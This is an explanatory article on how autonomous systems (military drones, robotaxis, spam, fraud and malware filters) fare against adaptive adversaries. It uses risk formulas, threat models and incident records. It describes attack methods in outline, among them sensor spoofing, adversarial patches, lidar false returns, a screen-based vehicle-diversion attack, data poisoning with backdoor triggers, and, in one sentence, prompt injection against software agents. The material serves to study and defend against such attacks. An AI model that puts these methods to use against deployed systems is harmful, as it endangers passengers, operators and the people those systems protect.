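# Robustness of autonomous systems against intelligent adversaries

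## What changes when an autonomous system has an intelligent adversary?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that people have given limited authority to choose its own actions. Examples include self-driving cars, drones that navigate themselves, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Engineers mostly judge such systems by how well they cope with weather, wear, clutter and chance. Robustness against an intelligent adversary is a different property. It is the ability to keep doing the job when an opponent studies the system, chooses conditions meant to make it fail, and changes method after the owner repairs it.

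In its *Summer Study on Autonomy*, the US Defense Science Board (2016) used the presence of an intelligent adversary to distinguish military from commercial autonomy. It wrote that commercial applications rarely face "intelligent adversaries that try to actively defeat the technology in use", with cyberspace as a "notorious" exception, while many military applications would have to withstand "deception, assault, and counter-autonomy technologies". Deception means misleading a system or its operator by hiding what is there or showing what is not. Assault means defeating a system by physical force or by overwhelming it with targets and demands. Counter-autonomy, which the Board defined four years later, is the broadest of the three terms.

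The Board gave three reasons why the Defense Department could not count on industry to build everything it needed. First, a company can often arrange the surroundings to make the machine's decisions easy, as in a warehouse, while armed forces must usually take the environment as they find it. Second, a company can give the machine the easy parts of a problem and leave the hard parts to people, which may be impossible in contested territory. Third, a company's product seldom has someone working to defeat it. The Board listed these differences separately, but an adversary makes the first two worse. Jamming, which drowns out a radio signal, can cut off the person who would have handled the hard parts. An adversary can also arrange the environment to the machine's disadvantage by hiding real vehicles and setting out decoys.

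The Board was a federal advisory committee that gave the Secretary of Defense independent advice. Armistead (2020), in *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*, describes it as nearly fifty retired leaders from the military, government and industry. The Board finished gathering evidence for the autonomy study in August 2015, so its account of commercial systems is more than eleven years old. It judged that self-driving cars and delivery drones did "not yet" face a motivated adversary, but expected this to change because they were already leaving controlled settings. It gave no figures on how often commercial systems were attacked. The War Department (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, merged the Board with the Defense Innovation Board in January, and it no longer exists under its old name.

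### Autonomy and counter-autonomy

In 2016 the Board described autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity authorised to act within specific boundaries. It classed machines that follow fixed rules without deviation as automated rather than autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to devise different courses of action and choose among them, using what it knows of the world, itself and the situation. The definition covers software alone, such as planning and advisory programs, as well as robots and vehicles.

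A later task force used a looser definition. The executive summary of its counter-autonomy study (Defense Science Board, 2020) defines an autonomous system as any physical or digital system that can act "in accordance with delegated and bounded authority". The task force chose this broad wording because autonomous functions were being added to many systems piecemeal. The breadth is useful for security because an opponent can attack a single autonomous function in a crewed aircraft, even though the aircraft as a whole is not autonomous.

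In the same summary, counter-autonomy covers every capability or tactic that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission. Examples include destroying the machine, confusing its sensors, poisoning its data, breaking in through a network, and causing the human operator to lose trust in it. The Board used the term counter-counter-autonomy inconsistently. The task force's chairmen used it for protecting American systems, and tied it to the integrity of every component over a system's life. In the main text, it is something adversaries use to degrade American weapons. The protective sense is more useful, and refers to measures that keep an autonomous system working when an opponent uses counter-autonomy against it.

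### Accident and adversary

Wind can knock over a stop sign, and so can a person who wants a self-driving car to run through the junction. The car's camera records the same scene either way, but the person can choose the junction and the hour. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, used the fallen sign as an example of an attack that needs no knowledge of machine learning, and pointed out that designers must plan for missing signs anyway. A system is robust to accidents if it performs well across the situations that arise from nature and ordinary use, at the rates they normally occur. To be robust to an adversary, it must also perform well in the situations an opponent can bring about, however rare they would otherwise be.

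Making a system more robust to accidental faults can make it less robust to an adversary. Designers give a drone a return-to-base mode so that it does not crash when it loses its link. The Defense Science Board listed such fail-safe modes among the design requirements that an adversary might exploit. Anyone who can cut the link can send the drone home and end its mission.

Statisticians have a compact way to write the distinction. Ordinary risk is

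E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Here x is one input, such as a camera image stored as a list of numbers, and y is the correct answer for it, such as "truck". The system is f, and f(x) is its answer. L is the loss, which measures how bad that answer is. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the average over all the pairs of x and y that occur in ordinary use, weighted by how often each pair occurs. With the 0-or-1 loss, ordinary risk is the error rate.

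Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary alter each input before it reaches the system. That gives the adversarial risk:

E[ max over d in S of L(f(x + d), y) ]

The new symbol d is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the adversary can make. For each input, the adversary picks the most damaging change in S, and the formula averages these worst-case results. A truck with tape on its roof is still a truck, so the correct answer y stays the same.

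If the adversary's only option in S is to change nothing, adversarial risk equals ordinary risk, and *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) treats ordinary risk as this special case. Enlarging S can raise the adversarial risk but never lower it. Calling a system "robust" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated S. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reports that the field has no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk and that papers often leave the adversary's permitted strategies unclear, although several of the definitions coincide under suitable conditions.

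The maximum damage is also hard to measure. Testers normally can't compute it exactly for a large neural network, so they run a particular attack and record the damage. If the attack misses the most damaging change, the result underestimates the maximum. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed how large the gap can be by attacking published defences for image classifiers with stronger search methods. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for one defence, and from 75% to zero for another.

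### One input in a million

Suppose a fault makes a system fail on one input in a million, and each mission involves a thousand inputs. If the inputs arise by chance, the failure will occur in about one mission in a thousand, and most owners would give the fault low priority. An adversary who knows the input and can present it to the system will cause the failure on every mission.

In the notation above, with the simple loss, the ordinary risk is 0.000001. The same fault gives an adversarial risk of 1 if the opponent can turn every input into the trigger with some change in S, because the maximum loss is then 1 for every input. If the opponent can reach the trigger from only one input in a hundred, the adversarial risk is about 0.01, which is still ten thousand times the ordinary risk.

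The opponent first has to find the trigger, which would take a million attempts on average by random guessing. That offers little protection if the opponent has a copy of the software and can test a thousand inputs a second, because the search would then take about 17 minutes. A guided search may need far fewer attempts.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared how many trials it takes to find a failure with random testing and with a guided search. The researchers trained controllers to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and counted a fall as a catastrophic failure. Starting from random postures, the median controller fell about once in 110,000 trials. The researchers then trained a second network to predict which starting postures were dangerous, using records from earlier versions of the same controller, which fell more often but in related ways. When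 they used this predictor to choose postures, they found a fall in a median of 33 trials. The search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. On a simulated driving task, finding a failure took a median of 1,000 random trials or 5 guided ones.

The testers had the training records, which a real opponent would seldom have. But the testers used only starting conditions that could arise in normal operation, and an opponent would not be limited to those.

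Random testing limits what an owner can learn about rare failures, because being 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million random trials without a failure. In the humanoid experiment, 36 of 50 versions of the controller never fell during random testing, so those tests could not rank those 36. The guided tests quickly exposed the weak versions and identified one that was more than three times as reliable. A clean record over many random trials is decent evidence about accidents but poor evidence about an opponent, who does not sample at random.

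### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the adversary knows and wants, and what it can reach and change. It fixes the set S and several things that are not in the formula.

Adversaries differ in their aims. An opponent may need the system to make a particular error, such as labelling a tank a school bus, or may be content with any label other than "tank". The second aim is easier to achieve. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort aims more broadly into disrupting a system's service, making it produce wrong outputs, and extracting private information from it. They also distinguish attackers by what they control, since altering the training data, the source code or the live inputs makes different attacks possible.

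Researchers discuss the attacker's knowledge more than any other part of a threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Many cases fall between the two, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they require only the access that normal users have. They recommend white-box analysis to test a system against the worst case.

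An opponent can learn more about military equipment over time. A weapon that has never left its depot is close to a black box, and the opponent cannot even submit inputs to it. Once examples crash or are captured, the opponent may recover the software and work towards a white-box attack. Commercial hardware is even easier to study because an opponent can buy it. The Defense Science Board pointed to a quadcopter with autonomous flight control sold online for $400. A defence that works only while its design stays secret may therefore not last long in the field.

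Who moves first also matters. If the attacker must commit first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them, which Gilmer and colleagues describe as a significant advantage. When a system is fielded, though, the defender usually commits first by settling on a design. The attacker then observes it and responds, and the exchange repeats for as long as the system stays in service.

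A precisely defined threat model may not match any real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker received a randomly chosen image and could make only a small numerical change to it, often too slight for a person to see. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to be that subtle, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign. A low adversarial risk against tiny changes accurately describes S, but the owner may learn very little from it about the opponent.

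### Points open to attack

The Board's 2016 study grouped autonomy technologies into sensing, thinking and deciding, acting, and teaming with people and other machines. An opponent can interfere with each of these, and with learning.

Sensing is the most exposed part of an autonomous system, because it has to take in signals from an environment where the opponent can also act. A decoy is a false object or signal meant to pass for a real target. Spoofing replaces a true signal, such as one from a navigation satellite, with a false one. These attacks don't alter the system's software, and every later step can work correctly on false input.

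An adversary can attack a system's decision-making even when its sensor data is accurate. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned model get it wrong. Hand-written rules are also vulnerable. The Board suggested using deception to confuse an enemy's rule-based logic, or overloading the processors in a swarm of vehicles. Against a software agent that reads documents and messages, an adversary can try prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

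An opponent can stop a system from acting by destroying or obstructing it, or by triggering a safety mode that makes it abort. An opponent can also jam communication links to cut the system off from orders and data, and may be able to insert code through a link that accepts over-the-air software updates.

An adversary may attack a model's learning long before the mission. Poisoning corrupts the data or other material from which a model learns. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that a chosen trigger sets off later. The trigger is another one-in-a-million input, but the opponent doesn't have to search for it because they chose it. Systems that keep learning in service are exposed to these attacks for longer. The Board warned that an adversary could "mis-train" them by staging misleading circumstances.

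An adversary can also exploit the human operator. Distracted operators are bad at suddenly taking over from a system in trouble, a weakness the Board called well documented, and an adversary can choose when they have to do it. Operators will also act on a system's errors if they trust it too much, or leave it unused if they trust it too little. The Board noted that an adversary could neutralise a system by increasing the risk that it would harm bystanders or its own side. The commander would then have good reason not to use the system, even if it was working perfectly.

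## Why do commercial autonomous systems rarely face active adversaries?

Commercial autonomous systems are often easy to attack. Anyone can stop a driverless taxi by standing in front of it. These systems seldom face intelligent adversaries, mainly because an attack brings little profit and a real risk of arrest. In war, the gain is large and attackers don't risk arrest. Driverless taxis are the hardest civilian test of this explanation because they travel public streets with no employee on board, and some people resent them.

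### The attacker's calculation

A person who weighs the consequences will attack only if

p × G > C + q × F

Here p is the chance of success, G is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attempt. F is the penalty, such as a prison sentence or the loss of equipment, and q is the chance of suffering it. The left side is the expected gain, and q × F is the expected penalty.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary attacks. All the amounts are illustrative and none is an estimate.

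| | Warehouse robot | Driverless taxi | Military drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Divert a parcel | Stop the car and rob the rider | Save an armoured vehicle from the drone |
| Value of success (G) | $200 | $300 | $2,000,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected gain (p × G) | $40 | $150 | $600,000 |
| Cost of the attempt (C) | $500 | $50 | $20,000 |
| Expected penalty (q × F) | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000 | 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 |
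| Average result | −$5,460 | −$1,900 | +$530,000 |

Moderate changes to these numbers would not reverse the results. The robber would break even only if the risk of arrest fell from one in ten to one in 200. The soldiers would still gain on average if their attack worked only 4% of the time. A military drone can therefore attract attacks that nearly always fail, while no thief would attempt a robbery with such a low chance of success.

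The penalties for attacking commercial and military systems differ in kind as well as size. A warehouse thief has to get into a building, and a robber has to stand in the street in view of a self-driving car's cameras. Soldiers who jam a drone risk return fire, but they are already in range of the enemy, so jamming adds little to their danger.

Repetition widens the gap. Suppose a technical attack costs D to develop, and the attacker can then use it n times. It pays only if

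n × (p × G − C − q × F) > D

Repeating an attempt that has a negative average result adds to the loss. A robber who runs a one-in-ten risk of arrest each time has a 65% chance of at least one arrest after ten attempts. By contrast, an army that finds a way to defeat one drone can use it against every drone of that type until the enemy changes the design. An online fraudster can also repeat a trick cheaply and from another country.

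The formula assumes that people calculate, which someone in a rage may not do. It also doesn't specify what counts as G, which can include protest, amusement or revenge as well as money. It therefore predicts that attacks for profit will be rare, but that people will still commit hostile acts that take little money or effort for other reasons, especially where punishment is unlikely.

### What operators do

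Companies can reduce the incentive to attack their systems. A warehouse owner controls who enters, which makes an attack harder to attempt and less likely to succeed. A taxi company cannot close the street, but it can choose where and when to operate. CBT News reported that during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, kept running in San Francisco but paused service where it expected protests. An army usually cannot withdraw its drones from places where it expects the enemy.

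Cameras and police raise the risk of arrest for people who attack or misuse commercial autonomous systems. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) reports that two teenagers fired gel beads from the back seat of a Waymo in July 2026. The company stopped the car and called the police, who detained them. The public pays for most of this protection.

Insurance lets the owner treat an occasional wrecked car as a business cost, although it doesn't deter attackers. A commander who loses a reconnaissance drone at the wrong moment may lose people or a position, which no insurance policy covers.

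A driverless taxi can also get help from people. Waymo describes a remote assistance service in which a car contacts a human agent for help interpreting an unusual scene. If the difficulty persists, the car can usually stop. *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026), a study of vandalised vehicle cameras, likewise lists a safe stop among the fallbacks when software cannot restore a blocked image.

A self-driving car that stops when someone is close is less likely to be made to crash, but an attacker can use this behavior to trap it. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes an attack on a car carrying three passengers in San Francisco that January. A man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The car did not move while he stood close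 to it. Waymo's support staff told the passengers that they would not direct the car away with someone nearby, and that the locked doors would keep them safe. The attack lasted about six minutes, until cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

Waymo let its vehicle stay stopped for six frightening minutes rather than run anyone over. That choice is defensible on a city street, where the police are on their way, but an opponent in war could use the same rule to hold a vehicle still and destroy it.

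### Hostile acts against taxis and delivery robots

People were harassing driverless cars before the fleets were large. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) notes that in early field trials, some pedestrians and drivers forced the cars to give way, and some threw rocks. In July 2022, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, jumped on the bonnet of a Waymo car and damaged its windscreen, one of two attacks that month described in InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*.

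In the best-known protest, in the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and its then rival Cruise. A cone immobilised a car until someone removed it. The protesters had found a condition that made the system fail and then created it on purpose. Their gain was political. Residents quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) complained that the cars were erratic, broke traffic laws and failed to yield to pedestrians.

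Crowds have done the most visible damage. The Santa Monica Daily Press lists a Waymo burned in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024 and another in Los Angeles whose door and windows a crowd destroyed in January 2025. Nobody was arrested for the Los Angeles attack. In June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles set several Waymos on fire. *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* (Ticong) reports that the company had "no reason to believe" the protesters had singled out its cars, some of which had been dropping off passengers nearby. Waymo had more than 1,500 vehicles in four urban areas at the time.

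Individuals account for much of the repeated vandalism. In 2024 prosecutors charged one man with 17 counts of vandalism, alleging that he slashed the tyres of Waymos over three days in San Francisco. The cars' cameras had recorded the acts, according to OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024). In August 2025 prosecutors charged another man with four counts and sought to keep him in custody, according to the SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025).

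The attacks continued in 2026. In May, vandals in San Francisco smashed a Waymo with a rider trapped inside, according to the AI Incident Database. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood. In Denver, police suspect one man of throwing eggs at Waymos about 30 times since the service opened there in September, but they are not sure they can charge him with a crime, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The Denver case fits the formula well because eggs are cheap, the expected penalty is close to zero, and the man apparently enjoys it.

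Attempts to profit are much harder to find. In the clearest example, a passenger in Los Angeles told the New York Times that five men on electric bicycles surrounded his Waymo in May 2025, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. The passenger thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, looked for reports of a violent assault or robbery of a robotaxi passenger and found none, although its undated article warned that riders could be stuck in danger. A robber can easily stop the car but still has to get through a locked door while several cameras are recording.

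Delivery robots seem to be easier targets because they are small, slow and unattended, but a thief gets only a meal and a machine that is hard to resell. When two men tried to steal a Serve Robotics robot in Los Angeles, the robot's video helped the police secure convictions, 404 Media reported in 2023.

The most calculated disruption on record was a prank in which Riley Walz organised 50 people to order Waymos to one dead-end street at the same time (Hong, 2026, *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*). The resulting congestion led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning. The group gained only amusement, and it used the ordinary app to request more cars than the service could handle in one place, without breaking into any system or deceiving any sensor.

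Milder exploitation is probably more common than any of this. Users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said other vehicles cut in front of the cautious robotaxis. Drivers who do this gain only a few seconds, but it takes no effort and they don't get arrested for it.

### Laboratory attacks and criminal use

Researchers have published many attacks that are more sophisticated. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and sorts them into 20 methods. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines 121 papers covering cars, ground robots and drones. The targets include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

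There appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal using an adversarial patch or false lidar signals against a driverless taxi in service. The closest incident was much cruder. In 2024 a man in San Francisco tried to cover the sensors of a stopped driverless taxi with passengers inside, and effectively disabled it, according to the New York Times. Civil aircraft and ships, however, do face deliberate interference with satellite navigation.

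*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found a similar gap in supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning in general. Academics had carried out some of these attacks on production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker in computer security who used the mathematical optimisation common in research papers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites that finding for attacks on network intrusion detectors.

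Sensor attacks are harder to recognize than vandalism, so a lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that they are rare. A car that brakes for a false lidar signal may appear to have a software fault. However, a thief who used the trick to rob someone would still leave a victim and a police report, so a long run of profitable attacks would be difficult to hide.

Criminals may leave adversarial attacks alone because many are less reliable on commercial products than in the laboratory. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models against published methods of hiding road signs. Only 2 of 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle had any effect, a rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers. The attacks that did work could be completely reliable, but an attacker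 could not count on a method working on another model.

Lidar attacks face physical limits. Zhang and colleagues judged it difficult to make a modern lidar register a false object less than five metres away, the range needed to force an emergency stop directly. They thought it more feasible to create a moving false object further away, so that the car's software would predict a collision and brake, but the attacker would have to keep up the deception over many successive readings. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports what it describes as the first real-world demonstration of using false laser returns to mislead a moving robot about its own position.

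*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed with profit in mind. It aims to divert a camera-guided car, such as a cash transport, to a destination the attacker chooses. An attacking vehicle drives in front of the victim and shows patterns on a large rear screen, each designed to make the victim turn or go straight. A rear-facing camera monitors the victim's response, and software changes the pattern to correct its course. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in simulation, and the researchers also tested it on a small model car.

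The laboratory result is impressive, but the attack would be an expensive way to rob someone. The attacker needs a vehicle with a screen, patterns prepared for the city's streets, and either a copy of the victim's driving model or patterns that transfer to it from another model. The attacking vehicle must also stay in front of the victim for the whole route. Five men on bicycles can already stop a taxi more cheaply. The extra expense makes sense only if the prize is large and the victim must not notice, as with the cash transport, and an ordinary taxi ride meets neither condition.

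Vandals can also seriously impair a vehicle's perception with crude methods. Choudhry and Das describe camera lenses as the easiest part of a vehicle to attack, because anyone can cover one without special knowledge or equipment. They applied simulated paint, stickers and mud to 500 images and ran a standard object detector on them. The detector found only 59% of the objects it had found in the clean versions. They tested single camera images, not a complete car with lidar and radar.

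### What Waymo's safety figures measure

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 expected of average human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo bases its count on crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator, and publishes the data so that others can check the comparison.

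These figures cover ordinary hazards, such as speeding drivers and pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars, and do not measure resistance to an opponent. A hostile act enters the statistics only if it leads to a qualifying crash. The man who held up a taxi for six minutes in January 2026 added nothing to the injury count unless someone was hurt in a collision. A car that burns while stationary may not appear in the injury figures either.

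The insurance evidence has the same limit. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles in which its service had 88% fewer property damage claims than the overall population of human drivers. The study compared third-party claims, which other people make for harm involving the cars, so it would not count Waymo's own losses, such as slashed tyres.

The mileage record can be used to estimate ordinary risk but not adversarial risk, because it covers few situations in which anyone was trying to defeat the car's perception or planning.

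### Did small fleets keep attackers away?

A simpler explanation for the Defense Science Board's 2016 observation is that driverless cars were then few and mostly experimental, so there was little to attack. If so, adversaries would appear once the fleets grew.

The fleets have grown rapidly. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver in February 2023, and it now covers about four million a week, according to Stumpf. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and it provided 15 million trips in 2025. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 of its cars.

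Hostile acts against the cars spread to new cities as the service expanded, and in Denver they began in the month it opened. The small-fleet explanation was therefore partly right. It is unclear whether the rate per trip has risen, because there is no complete public count and newspapers may be less likely to report a broken window now than in 2022. The rate is probably low, though, since even a thousand attacks in 2025 would have been one per 15,000 trips.

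After more than 270 million miles of driving, the known attackers still use their hands, eggs, knives and fire, and the most sophisticated used the booking app. If the small number of vehicles were the only thing holding back technical attacks, a few should have surfaced by now. This suggests that technical attacks are rare mainly because attackers don't think they are worth the effort. It doesn't settle the matter, because a few thousand taxis are still a small market for a criminal who has to spend heavily on developing a method.

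Growth could also make attacks more profitable. As more cars run the same software, a criminal can reuse a successful method more often and more easily recover a high development cost. Driverless vehicles that carry valuable freight would raise the gain, and an attack that worked remotely would remove most of the risk of arrest. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which supplies software to carmakers, told Hong that AI was already helping attackers find weaknesses and develop ways to exploit them much faster. QNX has a commercial interest in that warning, but faster development would lower D, which would help attackers who already profit on each attempt, though not the robber in the table, who loses money even with a free method.

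## Why is cyberspace the exception?

An online fraudster has much better odds than the taxi robber. Attempts over a network cost almost nothing, arrests are rare, and a trick that works on one computer often works on all others running the same software. These differences largely explain why the Defense Science Board treated cyberspace as an exception.

### How a network changes the calculation

An attacker on a network can work from another country. The police must then identify the attacker and obtain a foreign government's help, and each requirement lowers the chance of a penalty (q). Attackers have also become harder to identify. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, so investigators cannot recognise a group by its usual tools.

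Networks also give attackers quick feedback. A server that rejects a request usually does so within a second, and the attacker can change the request and try again. This reduces the effort of developing a method (D). By contrast, someone testing a false lidar signal on a taxi has to go out into the street, and may never learn why the car braked.

The gain (G) often comes directly as money, or as data that a thief can sell. One successful attack can also harm many organizations. In November 2026, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

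These conditions make very low success rates profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudster spends $1,000 preparing a fake invoice and a list of addresses. Each message costs $0.00002 to send and adds another $0.00002 in expected penalties. If no filter blocks the messages, one recipient in 100,000 pays $100.

| | No filter | Filter stops 90% | Filter stops 90%, fraudster sends more | Filter stops 97%, fraudster sends more |
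|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 10 million | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Victims | 100 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| Income | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Sending cost and expected penalty | $400 | $400 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Preparation | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average result | +$8,600 | −$400 | +$5,000 | −$2,000 |

A filter that stops 90% of messages ruins the first campaign, but the fraudster recovers by sending ten times as many. If the filter stops more than 96%, each extra message loses money on average, so sending more no longer helps. The filter has to stay above that level while the fraudster looks for ways to bring it down. The taxi robber could never work at such odds, because with one success in 100,000 attempts at $50 each, he would spend $5 million for every $300 he stole.

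### The filter and the spammer

No company could hire enough people to read every email or check every card payment, so defenders automated this screening early. Their filters have faced adaptive opponents ever since.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described the contest between a spam filter and a spammer as a game. They pointed out that a filter which merely keeps up with changing data misses something important, because the spammer's changes depend on the filter itself. Their filter used a standard method called naive Bayes, which gives each message x a score:

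score(x) = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(word | spam) is the share of spam that contains a particular word. Σ means the filter adds the terms for all the words it checks. Words common in spam raise the score, and words common in ordinary mail lower it. The filter blocks the message if the score passes a threshold.

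The spammer looks for the cheapest change that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes it only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

Here x′ is the altered message, W is the cost of the alteration, and ΔU is what the spammer gains by getting the message delivered. Suppose a message is 4.2 points over the threshold and each innocent word takes off 0.6. Seven added words will get it through. If each word costs one unit and delivery is worth 20, the spammer adds them. A message 15 points over would need 25 words, which would cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer wouldn't add them.

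The filter's designer moves next, and can work out what a spammer who reasons this way would send. The improved filter estimates how likely it is that a message is disguised spam:

P′(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

An innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if it is just what the spammer would have produced from a common piece of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when a blocked legitimate message counted as ten times worse than a missed spam message.

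| Spammer's move | Spam missed by the plain filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves messages unchanged | 94 | Not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The spammer got every message past the plain filter by adding words. The improved filter reduced the misses to their level before the attack without blocking any legitimate mail. It did worse when the spammer used synonyms, missing about a third of the spam.

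These results overstate how well the defender would do in practice. The researchers assumed that each side knew the other's costs, that the spammer knew the original filter completely, and that the spammer didn't expect the filter to change. The designers of the improved filter therefore knew the spammer's exact strategy. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, too. However, they showed that an attacker could efficiently learn enough about some simple kinds of filter to evade them, so keeping the filter secret gives limited protection.

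Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled. When the spammer used certain innocent words, the filter began to give them less weight as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped those words, the filter gave them more weight again, and the spammer went back to them. The improved filter beat the plain one in every round, but its performance kept swinging between two levels. Thirteen years later, Dritsoula et al. (2017) still described finding the best filter against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims as an open problem.

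### Payment fraud and malware

Card companies and banks are in a similar contest with thieves. A model scores each payment for signs of fraud, such as an unusual amount, place or time. The bank approves payments with low scores and either blocks those with high scores or asks the customer to confirm them. When customers report fraud, the bank adds those cases to its records and retrains the model.

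Thieves adapt to the scoring. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title as Dalvi's, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge payment attracts attention and switch to frequent small ones. If the bank then counts payments per hour, the thieves may spread them over several cards. The bank therefore retrains each model on fraud designed to beat an earlier one. Some of that fraud is reported late, because a customer may not notice a false charge for weeks. Blocked payments are also hard to learn from, since the bank may never find out which were honest.

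Security companies use learned models to recognise malicious software. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that they had found a way round the model used by Cylance, a prominent seller of such products that BlackBerry had bought earlier that year. The same kind of alteration worked on most malicious programs. It succeeded with all ten of the most common ones of May 2019 and with nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

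Cylance confirmed the flaw but disputed the researchers' description of it as a universal bypass, because it affected only one of the product's protective components. Within days the company had corrected the scoring on its own servers and was preparing an update for customers' computers. It removed the model's most easily manipulated features and added checks for tampering. The researchers exposed a serious weakness in the model, but their percentages don't show how often a criminal would have got past all of a customer's defences.

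### What a weapon can copy

The companies that run these defences have learned to expect successful attacks. They monitor their systems constantly, release fixes quickly and use several layers of checks. Many also pay outsiders to report flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. They accept some losses because stopping every attack would mean blocking too many honest customers. Armed forces can copy some of these practices more easily than others.

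Autonomous systems are harder to monitor in the field than in cyberspace. The Defense Science Board recommended designing them so that people can tell, after deployment, whether they are working reliably and within their limits. An email provider can see an attack as it happens, but an enemy can jam a drone's link. A drone can store a log for later study, but the enemy can destroy the drone and its log, and the drones whose logs would be most useful are the least likely to come back.

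Fast updates are practical for drones that return to base between missions, but not for missiles in flight. Even for drones, the army must be able to test each correction quickly and protect the channel that delivers it.

Layered checks transfer better from cyberspace to weapons. A bank can back up its fraud model with a spending limit and a message to the customer's phone. A weapon can compare camera and radar data, so that an opponent has to deceive both sensors. But the second sensor adds weight and cost, and a human operator can't check the weapon's decisions if the enemy has cut the communications link.

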